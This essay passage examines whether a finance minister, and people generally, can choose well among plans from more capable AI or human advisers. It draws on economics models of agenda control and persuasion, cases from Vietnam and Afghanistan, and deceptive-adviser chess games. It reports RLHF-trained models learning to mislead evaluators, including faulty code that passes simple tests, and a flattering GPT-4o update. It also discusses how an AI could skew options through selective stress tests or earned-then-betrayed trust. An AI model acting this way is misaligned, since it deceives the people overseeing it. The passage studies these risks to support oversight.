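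Both were wrong. According to Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the second hose increased the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by only 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent with it on high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door, so the planned measure mostly reflected that existing difference. Compared with leaving the machine off, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F with the fan on high. Wentworth concluded that the second hose roughly doubles performance, though he warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he hadn't planned. A commenter replied that the one-hose machine had done what a buyer wants, since it had brought the room down to about 66°F on a day of about 86°F.

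The episode supports Wentworth's view that judging is hard, since two well-informed people misjudged a household appliance and had trouble interpreting their own test. But neither would have found it easier to build a better appliance than to judge this one. A commenter who shares Christiano's view complained that Wentworth had confused the claim that judging is *easier* than producing with the claim that judging is *easy*.

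If judging plans is easier than producing them, the minister does better to delegate the writing than to do it herself. But her choice is a real exercise of judgment only if she can also judge well enough to tell the three plans apart. In the selection formula, her *r* could be 0.1 for judging plans while her ability to write one is close to nil. Christiano would then be right that judging is easier, but the minister's choice would still be worth very little.

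### How many good-looking proposals are good

In another exchange with Christiano, Wentworth argued only from the number of possible proposals. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a human reviewer like good proposals for making AI safe, and some of those would also be good. Being good is a complicated extra condition, and in so large a space, each complicated condition shrinks the number of documents exponentially. Another participant suggested illustrative figures of 2²⁰⁰ proposals that look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ that would also work. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works. Reliably finding one would take 100 bits of selection for whether a proposal works, and selecting harder for how promising it looks would not provide any of those bits.

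Christiano replied that the same counting argument applies to proposals written by people, and would wrongly imply that almost all of people's persuasive work is wrong. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating to sociopathic humans, or to humans with somewhat different strengths. Wentworth answered that people can observe their own thinking and explain it to others, so others can trust the process as well as the document, whereas an AI system's real reasoning may be so unlike ours that faking a readable version is easier than actually reasoning that way. Christiano said the counting argument implied that judging a plan is no easier than producing one unless the judge is almost perfect, which seemed to him obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

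Probability theory shows what the count leaves out. The odds that an approved proposal is good are

odds that a draft is good × P(approved | good) / P(approved | bad).

Suppose a reviewer approves every good draft and 5 per cent of the bad ones, so the last factor is 20. If half the drafts are good, about 95 per cent of the approved ones are good. If one draft in 1,000 is good, only about 2 per cent of the approved ones are. A better reviewer improves the result in both cases, which supports Christiano's view. But the drafts' quality before review matters just as much, and the count is evidence about that quality only if the system picks at random among documents that look good. Training for approval pushes a system in that direction, but how far has to be tested by experiment.

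### What training for approval does

Christiano himself expects fooling a judge to be easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expects good work to soon become easier when the evaluation is long and informed critics can point out flaws. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested short evaluations in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or computer programs written to solve set problems.

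The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead, but it learned, for example, to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. This is good evidence that approval can rise without any improvement in quality, though the models are now old and a ministry would spend longer than ten minutes judging a plan.

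Later work found the same effect in other settings, including Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weaker AI judge. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. For AI systems that advise customers, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. Systems trained this way served people's real aims better than systems trained on immediate ratings. So judges do better when they can see results, even simulated ones. A minister could ask for simulations too, but she would have to trust whoever built the simulator.

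### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics shows how much a capable AI can offer when its work is easy to check. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, all written by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader can trust such a proof without trusting or even understanding the model that wrote it. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

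Human checking is much weaker, even in mathematics. Alfred Kempe made an honest mistake in his 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Even with a formal proof, people must still judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. For a theorem, this may only require reading a few lines. Wentworth imagines an AI system giving him a proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. A proof that the third plan is best for the country would have the same weakness. The minister would find it far more useful to have a proof that the plan's payments to savers never exceed the money in their fund, because she knows what that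 means and why she wants it.

### Asking for procedures instead of decisions

Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, proposes using advanced AI to write algorithms without giving it direct control. The AI would design a fixed set of rules, people would test the rules and decide whether to adopt them, and ordinary computers or officials would carry them out. Rivelli wants the AI to build the rules from small parts that testers can examine separately, and to explain each part's purpose. Engineers would prove the most safety-critical parts correct where they can, and monitor the whole system while it runs.

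The ministry could ask for a bank-closure procedure months before any bank fails. The procedure would set out who bears losses in what order and how much savers can withdraw each day. Officials could test it on past bank failures and send it back if they couldn't follow a step. The delay would do little harm because no bank would be about to fail. Elected bodies or voters might still choose among several AI-written procedures, as Rivelli expects, but they would have time to evaluate them.

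Rivelli relies heavily on the algorithms being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Deterministic algorithms are easier to test but can still be hard to understand. Entries in the Underhanded C Contest show that ordinary code can hide its author's intentions. Rivelli concedes that some simple deterministic rules behave in ways nobody can predict without running them, and that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced and deceptive AI. He also considers the objection that fixed rules may be too inflexible for ill-defined problems such as managing an economy. For example, a procedure for closing one bank could work in every test and still do harm in a crisis involving ten.

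### Sorting decisions by how well people can check them

Whether judging is easier than producing thus depends on the decision. Four kinds of check give a chooser very different amounts of help:

| Check available | Example | What the chooser can learn before committing | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem proved in Lean | That the stated claim follows from its assumptions | She may have asked for the wrong statement |
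| Quick test | A website that has to load | How it behaves in the cases she tries | She can repair it and try again |
| Slow outcome | A change to school funding | Mostly what forecasts and critics tell her | She can change course after years of harm |
| None until after an irreversible one-off | The sale of a failing bank | Only what forecasts and critics tell her | She can't undo it |

A single plan usually needs several of these checks. A computer can prove that the losses assigned in the bank rescue add up to the bank's total losses, as long as the figures are right. Officials can quickly test whether the payment software works, but they will learn only slowly how the rescue affects other banks' lending. If the rescue fails, they may not know why even years later. In Wentworth's example, 100 workers build a product, and if it fails, a worker who made one connector may never find out whether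 the connector was to blame.

The minister's three plans also differ in how easily she can reverse them. The sale in the first plan and the closure in the third are hard to undo. If the state takes over the bank under the second, she can still sell or close it later, when she knows more, although taxpayers carry the risk in the meantime and the shareholders have lost their money. So if she doubts her ability to judge the forecasts, she has a reason to prefer the second plan even without knowing which forecast is right. That reason isn't decisive, because waiting could cost more than a quick sale.

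### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Wentworth thinks his view could be tested, but only with a great deal of work, because it consists of weak claims about many things and each one takes a lot of research to check. Software is probably the best place to start. Researchers could train some AI systems to write good code and others only to get their code approved, then ask people of varying skill to judge the results. Judges would get one, ten or 100 hours, and half of them would also have an AI critic. Another group would write the code themselves, to test whether judging code is easier than producing it.

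The researchers shouldn't rely only on flaws they planted, since Wentworth worries most about flaws nobody thinks to look for. They could also count the flaws discovered over several years of use, and repeat the experiment with more capable systems. If Christiano is right, judges with more time and a critic will soon approve much less bad code. If Wentworth is right, many important flaws will get past even the best-equipped judges, because they and their critics don't know what to ask.

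An experiment would need about 80 judgments of bad code in each group to distinguish a 40 per cent rate of approving it from a 20 per cent rate. At 100 hours per judgment, that is 8,000 hours for one group, or more than four years of one person's full-time work. A government that expects to rely on AI-written plans could fund this. The result would also matter for policy, since Wentworth says that making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause would help a lot if people generally notice problems, and would mostly fail if they don't.

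## How the author of the options shapes the choice

A minister who could judge every plan perfectly might still lose control of the outcome if somebody else decides which plans she sees. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider developed this idea in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), a book on American democracy. He called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" and argued that political opponents rarely agree on what the issues are because whoever defines them gains power.

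### Rulers and their officials

The sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), described the political master as a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master was a king, a president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. Officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and they prefer a poorly informed parliament. In one respect an absolute monarch is weaker than a constitutional one, because he learns about his officials' work only from the officials, while the constitutional king also hears public criticism. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

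Officials who have to offer their superior a choice can still steer it. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, that a government department typically places its favourite option between two absurd ones, so a president who knew nothing could satisfy his departments by always picking the second of three.

A less deliberate case comes from the Vietnam War. In October 1964, an American official wrote a paper with five options for Vietnam, three of which allowed for negotiations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Just before the November election, President Lyndon Johnson asked a group of officials from several agencies to rethink the policy and bring him alternatives. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, part of the secret government history of the war known as the Pentagon Papers, describes these alternatives. Option A was to continue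 current operations, with reprisals for attacks. Option B added sustained military pressure on North Vietnam, and Option C was a milder campaign meant to get the North to negotiate.

Over the month, officials added low-level attacks on the North to A, made B faster and less flexible, and toughened C until it resembled the original B. All three options now included pressure on the North and set terms for talks that the North would never accept. Withdrawal hardly came up. The president's senior advisers then merged parts of A and C into a single two-phase plan. On 1 December Johnson approved the first phase and accepted in principle the second, a gradually escalating bombing campaign. The Pentagon Papers concluded that this process had ruled out "any real Presidential choice among viable options". The spread *s* in the formula for the value of a pick had shrunk almost to nothing, so even excellent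 judgment would have gained Johnson little.

No one had to plan this. Morton Halperin, who helped prepare the Pentagon Papers, said in Time's *The Rules of the Game* that because Johnson wanted a consensus, officials looked for a position they could all accept. The White House had probably also been giving the group some guidance. Johnson may therefore have helped narrow his own options without ever seeing the ones that were dropped.

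### Offers that only have to beat the default

Economists have worked out how much power the author of a proposal gains when the chooser can only accept or refuse it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an official who knows what voters want and proposes the largest budget they will approve, perhaps because, like many school superintendents, he believes in the service. If the voters refuse, the law determines what happens.

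Suppose a single chooser wants to spend as close to 50 as possible. The default is 20, so refusing leaves her 30 short, and she will accept any offer above 20 and below 80. A proposer who wants to spend as much as possible offers her 78, 85 and 95. She picks 78, as she would have if it were the only offer, and misses her target by 28. She has understood every option and made the right choice, but she is barely better off than if she had refused them all.

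If the default were 45, refusing would leave her only 5 below what she wants, so the proposer could get no more than 55. For any default below 50, the limit is 100 minus the default. If the default is 50 or more, the proposer can't raise spending at all. The chooser's control therefore depends heavily on how close the default is to what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them, because voters can then vote "no" without losing the service entirely.

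School districts in Oregon needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit, which depended partly on what the district had spent in 1916. Before 1987, the amount a district could spend after a "no" vote was often very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule let districts spend at least as much as the year before, without adjusting for inflation, even if voters said no. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this rule sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a "no" vote.

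The finance minister faces insolvency if she rejects every option, which puts her in the same position as an Oregon voter before 1987, or a worse one. A proposer with its own aims could get her to accept almost any rescue plan.

A good default protects a group less well than it protects one person. Suppose three ministers, A, B and C, share a fund of €90 million equally and decide by majority vote, and a proposer wants the money for itself. It first offers €31 million each to A and B and nothing to C, and A and B accept. It then offers A €32 million and C €1 million, and both accept. Finally, it offers B €1 million and C €2 million. They accept too, leaving the proposer with €87 million. These ministers are short-sighted, but looking ahead may not save them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that under fairly broad conditions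 a proposer who can make repeated offers gets its favourite outcome even from voters who look ahead, whatever the initial default. A lone minister with steady aims doesn't have this weakness, because she approves only changes that leave her better off.

### Persuading with true statements

Proposers can also control what the chooser learns about each option, sometimes by deceiving her. Gelb and Halperin (1972), in *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, describe how the CIA's Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell won President Kennedy's approval for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They assured him that if the landing failed, the invaders could escape to nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas. But fewer than a third of the invaders had any guerrilla training, and an almost impenetrable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. Dulles and Bissell had also persuaded Kennedy to exclude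 from the discussions most of the experts who might have pointed this out.

But a proposer doesn't need to say anything false. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict only the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation were perfect.

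The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report whatever he finds. He picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three innocent ones in seven. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge hears that the investigation has incriminated someone, the probability of guilt is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50 per cent.

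That is just enough, so she convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She also knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She can't do better by ignoring his reports, because they are true and she has nothing else to go on. With the investigation, she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everybody. The prosecutor therefore gets all the benefit of the investigation, as the proposer did with the menu of 78, 85 and 95.

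An AI system that favoured selling the bank could do something similar by choosing which stress tests to run on the other two plans, and every number in the summary could still be correct. The minister would be worse placed than the judge, who understands the investigation and draws the right conclusion from it. The minister might not realise that different tests would have made closing the bank look safer.

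### What an adviser can credibly tell her

The judge can rely on the prosecutor's report because the prosecutor has to disclose what he finds. Often, though, an adviser can freely make claims that the chooser can't check, which economists call *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much cheap talk can convey when the adviser and the chooser want different things.

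Suppose the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the adviser knows it. The chooser wants to spend exactly that amount, but the adviser always wants her to spend 10 more. If she believed his number, he would add 10 to the right amount. Expecting this, she would subtract 10, so he would add 20, and soon she could learn nothing from his numbers.

He can still tell her something, provided he is vague. Suppose he says "low" when the right amount is below 30 and "high" when it is above. She responds with the middle of each range, spending 15 or 65. If the right amount is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is equally far from both, so he has nothing to gain by lying. Below 30 he prefers the result of saying "low", and above 30 he prefers the result of saying "high". He would abuse a more precise code, so two messages are the most he can credibly use. In general,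 he can use N messages only if 2N(N − 1) times the extra amount he wants is less than 100:

| Extra amount the adviser wants | Most messages he can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing |

Something like this seems to have happened between the White House and the Pentagon. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) quotes a former White House official on how military planners learn to ask for 100,000 troops when they need 50,000, because they expect the White House to cut every request in half. Each side's behavior then confirms the other's suspicion, and the president learns little about what the mission needs from the request.

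Crawford and Sobel's argument doesn't depend on how clever the adviser is, so a wide capability gap does no harm here by itself. If the adviser wanted exactly what the chooser wants, he could tell her the right number and she could act on it, even if she understood little of how he found it. The outcome depends on whether their aims differ and whether she knows by how much.

She can also ask a second adviser. Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows when that works. Suppose the minister must decide how large a guarantee to give the bank's buyer and how much savers may withdraw each day. One adviser wants a larger guarantee than she does but shares her aims on withdrawals. The other wants a higher withdrawal limit but shares her aims on the guarantee. She should ask the first about withdrawals and the second about the guarantee, since neither has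 any reason to mislead her on that subject.

Battaglini proves that this works more generally. Even if each adviser is biased on both subjects, she can ask each about some combination of the two on which it has nothing to gain by lying. The biases can be any size, as long as they point in different directions. But if both advisers only want a larger guarantee, asking the second one doesn't solve her problem. The result also requires that both know the truth and don't collude, and that she knows which way each is biased. Since she doesn't have to understand the plans themselves, this could work even if the advisers are far more capable than she is.

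A second adviser can also expose an assumption that the first would rather not discuss. The Intercept (2021), drawing on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, describes an October 2009 meeting where President Obama's advisers discussed sending more troops to Afghanistan. Vice President Joe Biden asked General Stanley McChrystal whether his plan depended on having a strong partner in the Afghan government within about a year. McChrystal said it did. Biden then asked the ambassador, Karl Eikenberry, a former general, whether that was achievable, and Eikenberry said no. Someone who didn't understand counterinsurgency could still see the problem. Obama sent more troops anyway, so the exchange informed him without changing the main decision.

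### What returns power to the chooser

The budget example suggests several ways for a chooser to win back power, and a small extension shows how they hold up against a more capable proposer. Suppose the proposer designs its plans so well that each is worth 20 points more to her, at any level of spending, than one she could write herself. With a default of 20, she would now accept anything below 100, because better design makes up for 20 points of unwanted spending. The proposer's skill has increased its power over her. The table shows roughly how much it can get her to spend under different arrangements. In the last three rows, the default is still 20:

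| What limits the proposer | If its plans are no better than hers | If its plans are 20 points better |
|---|---|---|
| A default of 20 | 80 | 100 |
| A default of 45 | 55 | 75 |
| Her own plan to spend 50 | 50 | 70 |
| A ceiling of 60 that she can't lift | 60 | 60 |
| An equally capable rival that wants its own plan chosen | 50 | 50 |

The person choosing can add a plan of her own, which works like a better default because the proposer has to beat it. But as the capability gap widens, her plan becomes less competitive, and the proposer can use all of its advantage in design to get more spending. She also has to get her plan onto the menu. In 2009 General James Cartwright helped develop a plan for Afghanistan with only 20,000 extra troops, but his superior, Admiral Mike Mullen, told him "We're not providing that", according to Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*. By then Obama had spent two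 months asking for a range of options and felt the military was steering him towards one (HuffPost). McChrystal's menu had offered about 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 troops, but Obama eventually sent 30,000 and set a date for withdrawals to begin.

Officials' opposition can make an option hard to choose or carry out, even when it is on the menu. In *Gates resignation a factor in Obama's Afghanistan decision*, Woodward reported that one of Obama's aides warned that the defense secretary, Robert Gates, might resign if the president sent only 10,000 trainers. A president may also need the officials who opposed an option to carry it out. John F. Kennedy repeatedly pressed officials for a counterinsurgency option in Vietnam and chose it, but the effort failed, largely because of bureaucratic resistance (Good Authority). An AI system can't resign in protest, so a minister might find it easier to ask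 it for the same plan with half the guarantee. That would let her use the AI's skill in place of her own. But if it replied that half the guarantee wouldn't work, she might be unable to tell whether that was true.

A person choosing from a list can ask what was left out. Johnson could have asked why nobody had offered him withdrawal, because anyone could think of it. The best plan missing from an AI system's list may be one that no human would think of, and if the person choosing asks for other options, the same system writes the second list. She would do better with a standing rule that the system must include the plan that costs taxpayers least, the one that pays savers soonest and the one that is easiest to reverse. It should also keep a record of every test it ran, including those with unwelcome results. She couldn't read the whole record in a day, but another AI system could, so this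 remedy works across a wide gap in capability only with such help.

A chooser can get better options by setting her criteria before she sees them. Suppose the judge commits herself to convicting only if guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor's best investigation then incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, and she reaches the right verdict about 97 times in 100 instead of 70. This works only if she keeps to the commitment. Once she has read a report and thinks guilt is 50 per cent likely, she loses nothing by convicting, so a judge who decides case by case would never get the better investigation. The minister would likewise be tempted to break her ceiling of 60 when the only alternative to 78 was 20, and she might need a law to stop her. If no workable plan meets the ceiling, she is left with the default.

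When an AI is far more capable than the people choosing among its plans, their criteria work best if they can check for themselves whether a plan meets them. Officials can still apply a spending limit because they can count the money. A rule that the plan must have a 95 per cent chance of success is only as good as the estimate, which probably comes from the AI that proposed the plan.

**Rival proposers.** Weber describes rulers who kept experts in check by making them argue against one another before a council. In the budget example, if one system offers 78, a rival that wants its own plan chosen can offer 70, the first can answer with 62, and so on until they reach 50. Because the systems are equally capable, she also gets the full benefit of their better design, which she couldn't get from a good default or a plan of her own. But if both systems only want high spending and don't care whose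 plan wins, neither has a reason to undercut the other.

Someone must also compile the rival plans. Richard Nixon dreaded receiving a single compromise recommendation that he could only accept or reject, so his White House collected each agency's recommendations separately. But The Harvard Crimson reported that Kissinger and his staff screened them first, which gave Kissinger some of the power the agencies had lost. A third AI system that condensed two rivals' plans into a two-page summary for the minister would have similar power. Rivalry can still work when the systems are far more capable than she is, provided that they are well matched with each other and she can see which offer is closer to what she wants.

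**A sound default** requires the least of the chooser on the day, because she only has to know that she can live with the result of refusing. The ministry could prepare a temporary state-run bank that keeps customers' accounts open for a few weeks while officials study the plans. If she couldn't tell whether any plan was better than that, she could refuse them all and be no worse off than under the default. But she would also lose whatever a good plan would have gained her, and that loss grows as the system becomes more capable. The ministry also has to keep the proposer from influencing the default. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the default and the official can't change it. That assumption would no longer hold if the same AI system designed the temporary bank.

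### A proposer with no aim of its own

All of these models assume that the proposer wants something different from the chooser. A school superintendent wants a larger budget and a prosecutor wants convictions, but an AI system may have no such goal. If it did what the minister asked, it would offer her 50, and she would have little need for rivals or ceilings.

The menu could still be skewed. Training that rewards approval may lead a system to offer what the chooser already favours, much as Johnson's officials looked for what he would accept. If the minister believes that 50 is the right amount when 70 would serve her aims better, such a system offers her 50. Rivalry between two systems could make this worse, because they would compete to please her. Battaglini's method wouldn't help if both had learned to flatter her in the same way.

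A person may also supply the aim that the system lacks. An official who asks for "three ways to sell the bank" has already ruled out a state takeover, and the minister may never see his instructions. The models then fit quite well, with the official as the proposer and the AI system as a very capable assistant. The official may not mean to limit the minister's choice. In 1964, the working group treated an earlier policy document's commitment to keeping South Vietnam non-communist as settled, which is largely why it never seriously considered withdrawal. A ministry that tells its AI system that shareholders must keep something will likewise exclude plans that leave them nothing, even after everyone has forgotten who wrote that condition or why.

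In the models, the minister has to know the adviser's bias, which is in one respect easier to learn with software than with people. Officials could describe a thousand imaginary bank failures to the system, vary the wording and the minister's stated priorities, and count how often it offers or recommends each kind of rescue. If it recommended a sale almost as often when she put taxpayers first as when she put savers first, they would have reason to suspect a bias, even if they couldn't judge a single plan. No president could have repeated the same meeting with his generals a thousand times. The test would be less informative if the system could distinguish imaginary failures from real ones, and it would show only the biases that officials had thought to look for.

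## What chess shows about choosing among stronger advice

Whether people choose well among a far better adviser's suggestions is much easier to study in chess than in bank rescues, which are too rare and take too long to judge. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today's chess programs, called engines, are much stronger than any person. An engine can also review a finished game and work out what each move gained or lost, so researchers can separate good choices from good luck.

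### Advisers that may want the player to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed building two kinds of chess advisers. A friendly adviser is designed to help the player win, and a hostile one is designed to make her lose by giving bad advice that looks good. The player is assigned one at random and knows the odds of each kind, but not which she has. A hostile adviser is likely enough that she would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it.

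The advisers would learn by playing millions of games with an AI system as the player, and people could take its place later. The player would pick a move before hearing the advice, so that the researchers could measure whether the advice has any influence. She could then only keep her move or switch to a suggested one. Miller and colleagues most want to know how likely an adviser must be to be friendly before listening helps the player. They would consider it worse news if players had to ignore advisers less than 40 per cent likely to be friendly than if the threshold were 20 per cent.

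Sometimes a player who can't judge the advice should still follow it. Suppose a prize lies behind one of 100 doors and only the adviser knows which. A random guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so the player should listen if the adviser has more than a 1 per cent chance of being friendly. Hostile advice barely lowers her chance of winning, because she would probably have opened an empty door anyway. The same is true of a chess player in a nearly hopeless position. It may not be true of a minister facing insolvency on Monday, even if she feels her position is just as hopeless, because a bad rescue plan could leave her worse off than insolvency would.

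A friendly adviser has to earn trust, which is difficult because a hostile one can give the same advice. Miller and colleagues use another game of doors to explain when good advice proves good intentions. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors and hears a suggestion before each. If the first suggestion leads to the large prize, she can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give away the large prize to keep her from the small one.

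They then add a trap that does great harm, but only if she opens its door second. A hostile adviser will now give her the large prize first to win her trust. Suppose there are 1,000 doors, the small prize is worth 10 and the trap costs her 1,000. She should follow the second suggestion only if she was about 99 per cent sure from the start that the adviser was friendly. A ministry could reason the same way about an AI system that has handled small banks well for years. That record is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest system would have gained by behaving worse.

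Miller and colleagues don't claim that chess could prepare anyone for a system that can manipulate people into acting against their own interests. They also worry that AI developers who outwit a chess adviser might wrongly conclude they could handle a much more general one.

### Two games with human advisers

In November 2023 an organiser who goes by Zane ran two similar games with human advisers. A weak player faced a computer opponent while three stronger players advised him in a group chat. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted him to lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which Zane drew the role of honest adviser.

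The player, Alex, had a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane estimated the rating of the opponent, an engine called Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. At those ratings, Alex would normally beat it in about one game in 11, but he won this game in about two and a half hours.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisers. He played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, and he avoided positions that looked risky. He said the advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would never have considered. He also found judging moves much easier than finding them, as Paul Christiano would expect.

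But Alex was wrong about whom to trust: he thought it 70 per cent likely that Aphyer, a deceptive adviser, was the honest one. By the end, Adam, the other deceptive adviser, was 90 per cent sure that Zane was honest, and he was right. Adam had an advantage, since he knew he was lying himself and so had only two people to choose between. Still, his judgment fits Goldman's view that experts can judge one another in ways a novice can't.

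Aphyer had gained Alex's trust by giving good advice early on, planning to betray him later. At move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

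Nine moves later, Zane suggested pushing a pawn to reach an ending he thought was simply won. The others were suspicious, and Alex played another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. Miller and colleagues had already noted that a friendly adviser may need moves that look strong as well as being strong. But an adviser who picks moves partly for how they look is no longer completely honest, and a person choosing among AI plans would have trouble telling this from manipulation. One reader suggested that the adviser do it openly, by naming the best move, admitting that it looks suspicious and recommending a safer one.

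The win is weak evidence that people can handle deceptive advice, because the opponent played badly. It gave away pawns for nothing, and Aphyer thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the opponent had lasted another 15 moves.

The player, Max, lost the second game. He was new to chess, and his three advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The opponent, Komodo 10, was officially rated 1400, which Zane considered inflated. At move 22, one of the deceptive advisers, Blake, told Max to take a rook. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about the clock and took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and the game soon afterwards.

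Max said after the game that he was sure Blake had been lying. He was right but still lost, whereas Alex won despite trusting the wrong adviser. Max may have become sure only after losing his queen, and a correct suspicion helps only if the player has time to act on it.

The larger gap in skill also meant that Max couldn't follow the advisers more than a move or two ahead, so they had to argue from general principles, and Conor found it harder to show that his advice was better. A commenter took this as a reason to doubt that debate can keep AI safe. Both sides can cite sensible general rules, but the right move often depends on details that a beginner can't assess. The minister's debate over the third plan ended with a clause that she could read for herself, but Max's advisers had nothing that simple to show him.

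Readers disagreed about how much the second game proves. Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers meant. Zane thought this made the game a poorer test, and another commenter pointed out that a player who keeps misreading notation would lose even with three honest advisers. A third replied that confusion and lack of time are part of the problem the game is meant to imitate, since people who take advice from AI will also misunderstand that advice. On this view, a good adviser should anticipate and prevent such mistakes.

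This is a reasonable standard for an adviser who wants to help. However, the game was meant to measure the effect of deception, which would also have required games in which all three advisers were honest. Zane organised only two games. A commenter later suggested automating them, with language models in every role and chess engines of different strengths helping the advisers. This would allow thousands of games at any gap in skill.

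### Correspondence chess, where everyone has an engine

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. They can therefore spend a long time studying the moves that several engines suggest, then make the final decision themselves. The engines are much stronger than the players but are not designed to deceive them.

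*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how little room correspondence chess now leaves for a player's choices to affect the result. Jon Edwards had just won the 32nd world championship with two wins and no losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) adds that the other opponent he beat seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, and that the remaining 120 games of the final produced only one ordinary win.

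Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show how the share of draws in world finals has grown. The row for the 33rd final comes from Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*:

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
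| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The 32nd final had fewer draws than the 30th mainly because its last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games. The only wins in the 33rd were forfeits. Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died in December 2023 after drawing six games, and his other ten were forfeited, according to the short online biography *Aleksandr Dronov*. His opponents in those ten games became joint world champions. While the tournament was still running, Uri Blass wrote in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, an online thread started by Uski (2023), that he wouldn't be surprised if the only win came from somebody miscopying an engine's move.

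The draws in correspondence chess may result from the nature of the game, since a game in which neither side makes a serious mistake probably ends in a draw, whoever picks the moves. Some people instead conclude that human choice no longer matters. For example, a reader of Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*, complained that computers now play each other and the humans are unnecessary. In the selection formula, a pick can be worth nothing either because the chooser can't tell the options apart (*r* is close to zero) or because the options are equally good (*s* is close to zero).

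There is good evidence that *s* is small. Draws became more common as people improved, even in games without engines. A quarter of the games in the 1886 world championship match were drawn, compared with more than three-quarters of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Engines draw so often against each other that the organisers of their main championship start the games from unbalanced positions. Blass also noted that players can draw with moves that the engine Stockfish neither suggests nor classifies as mistakes.

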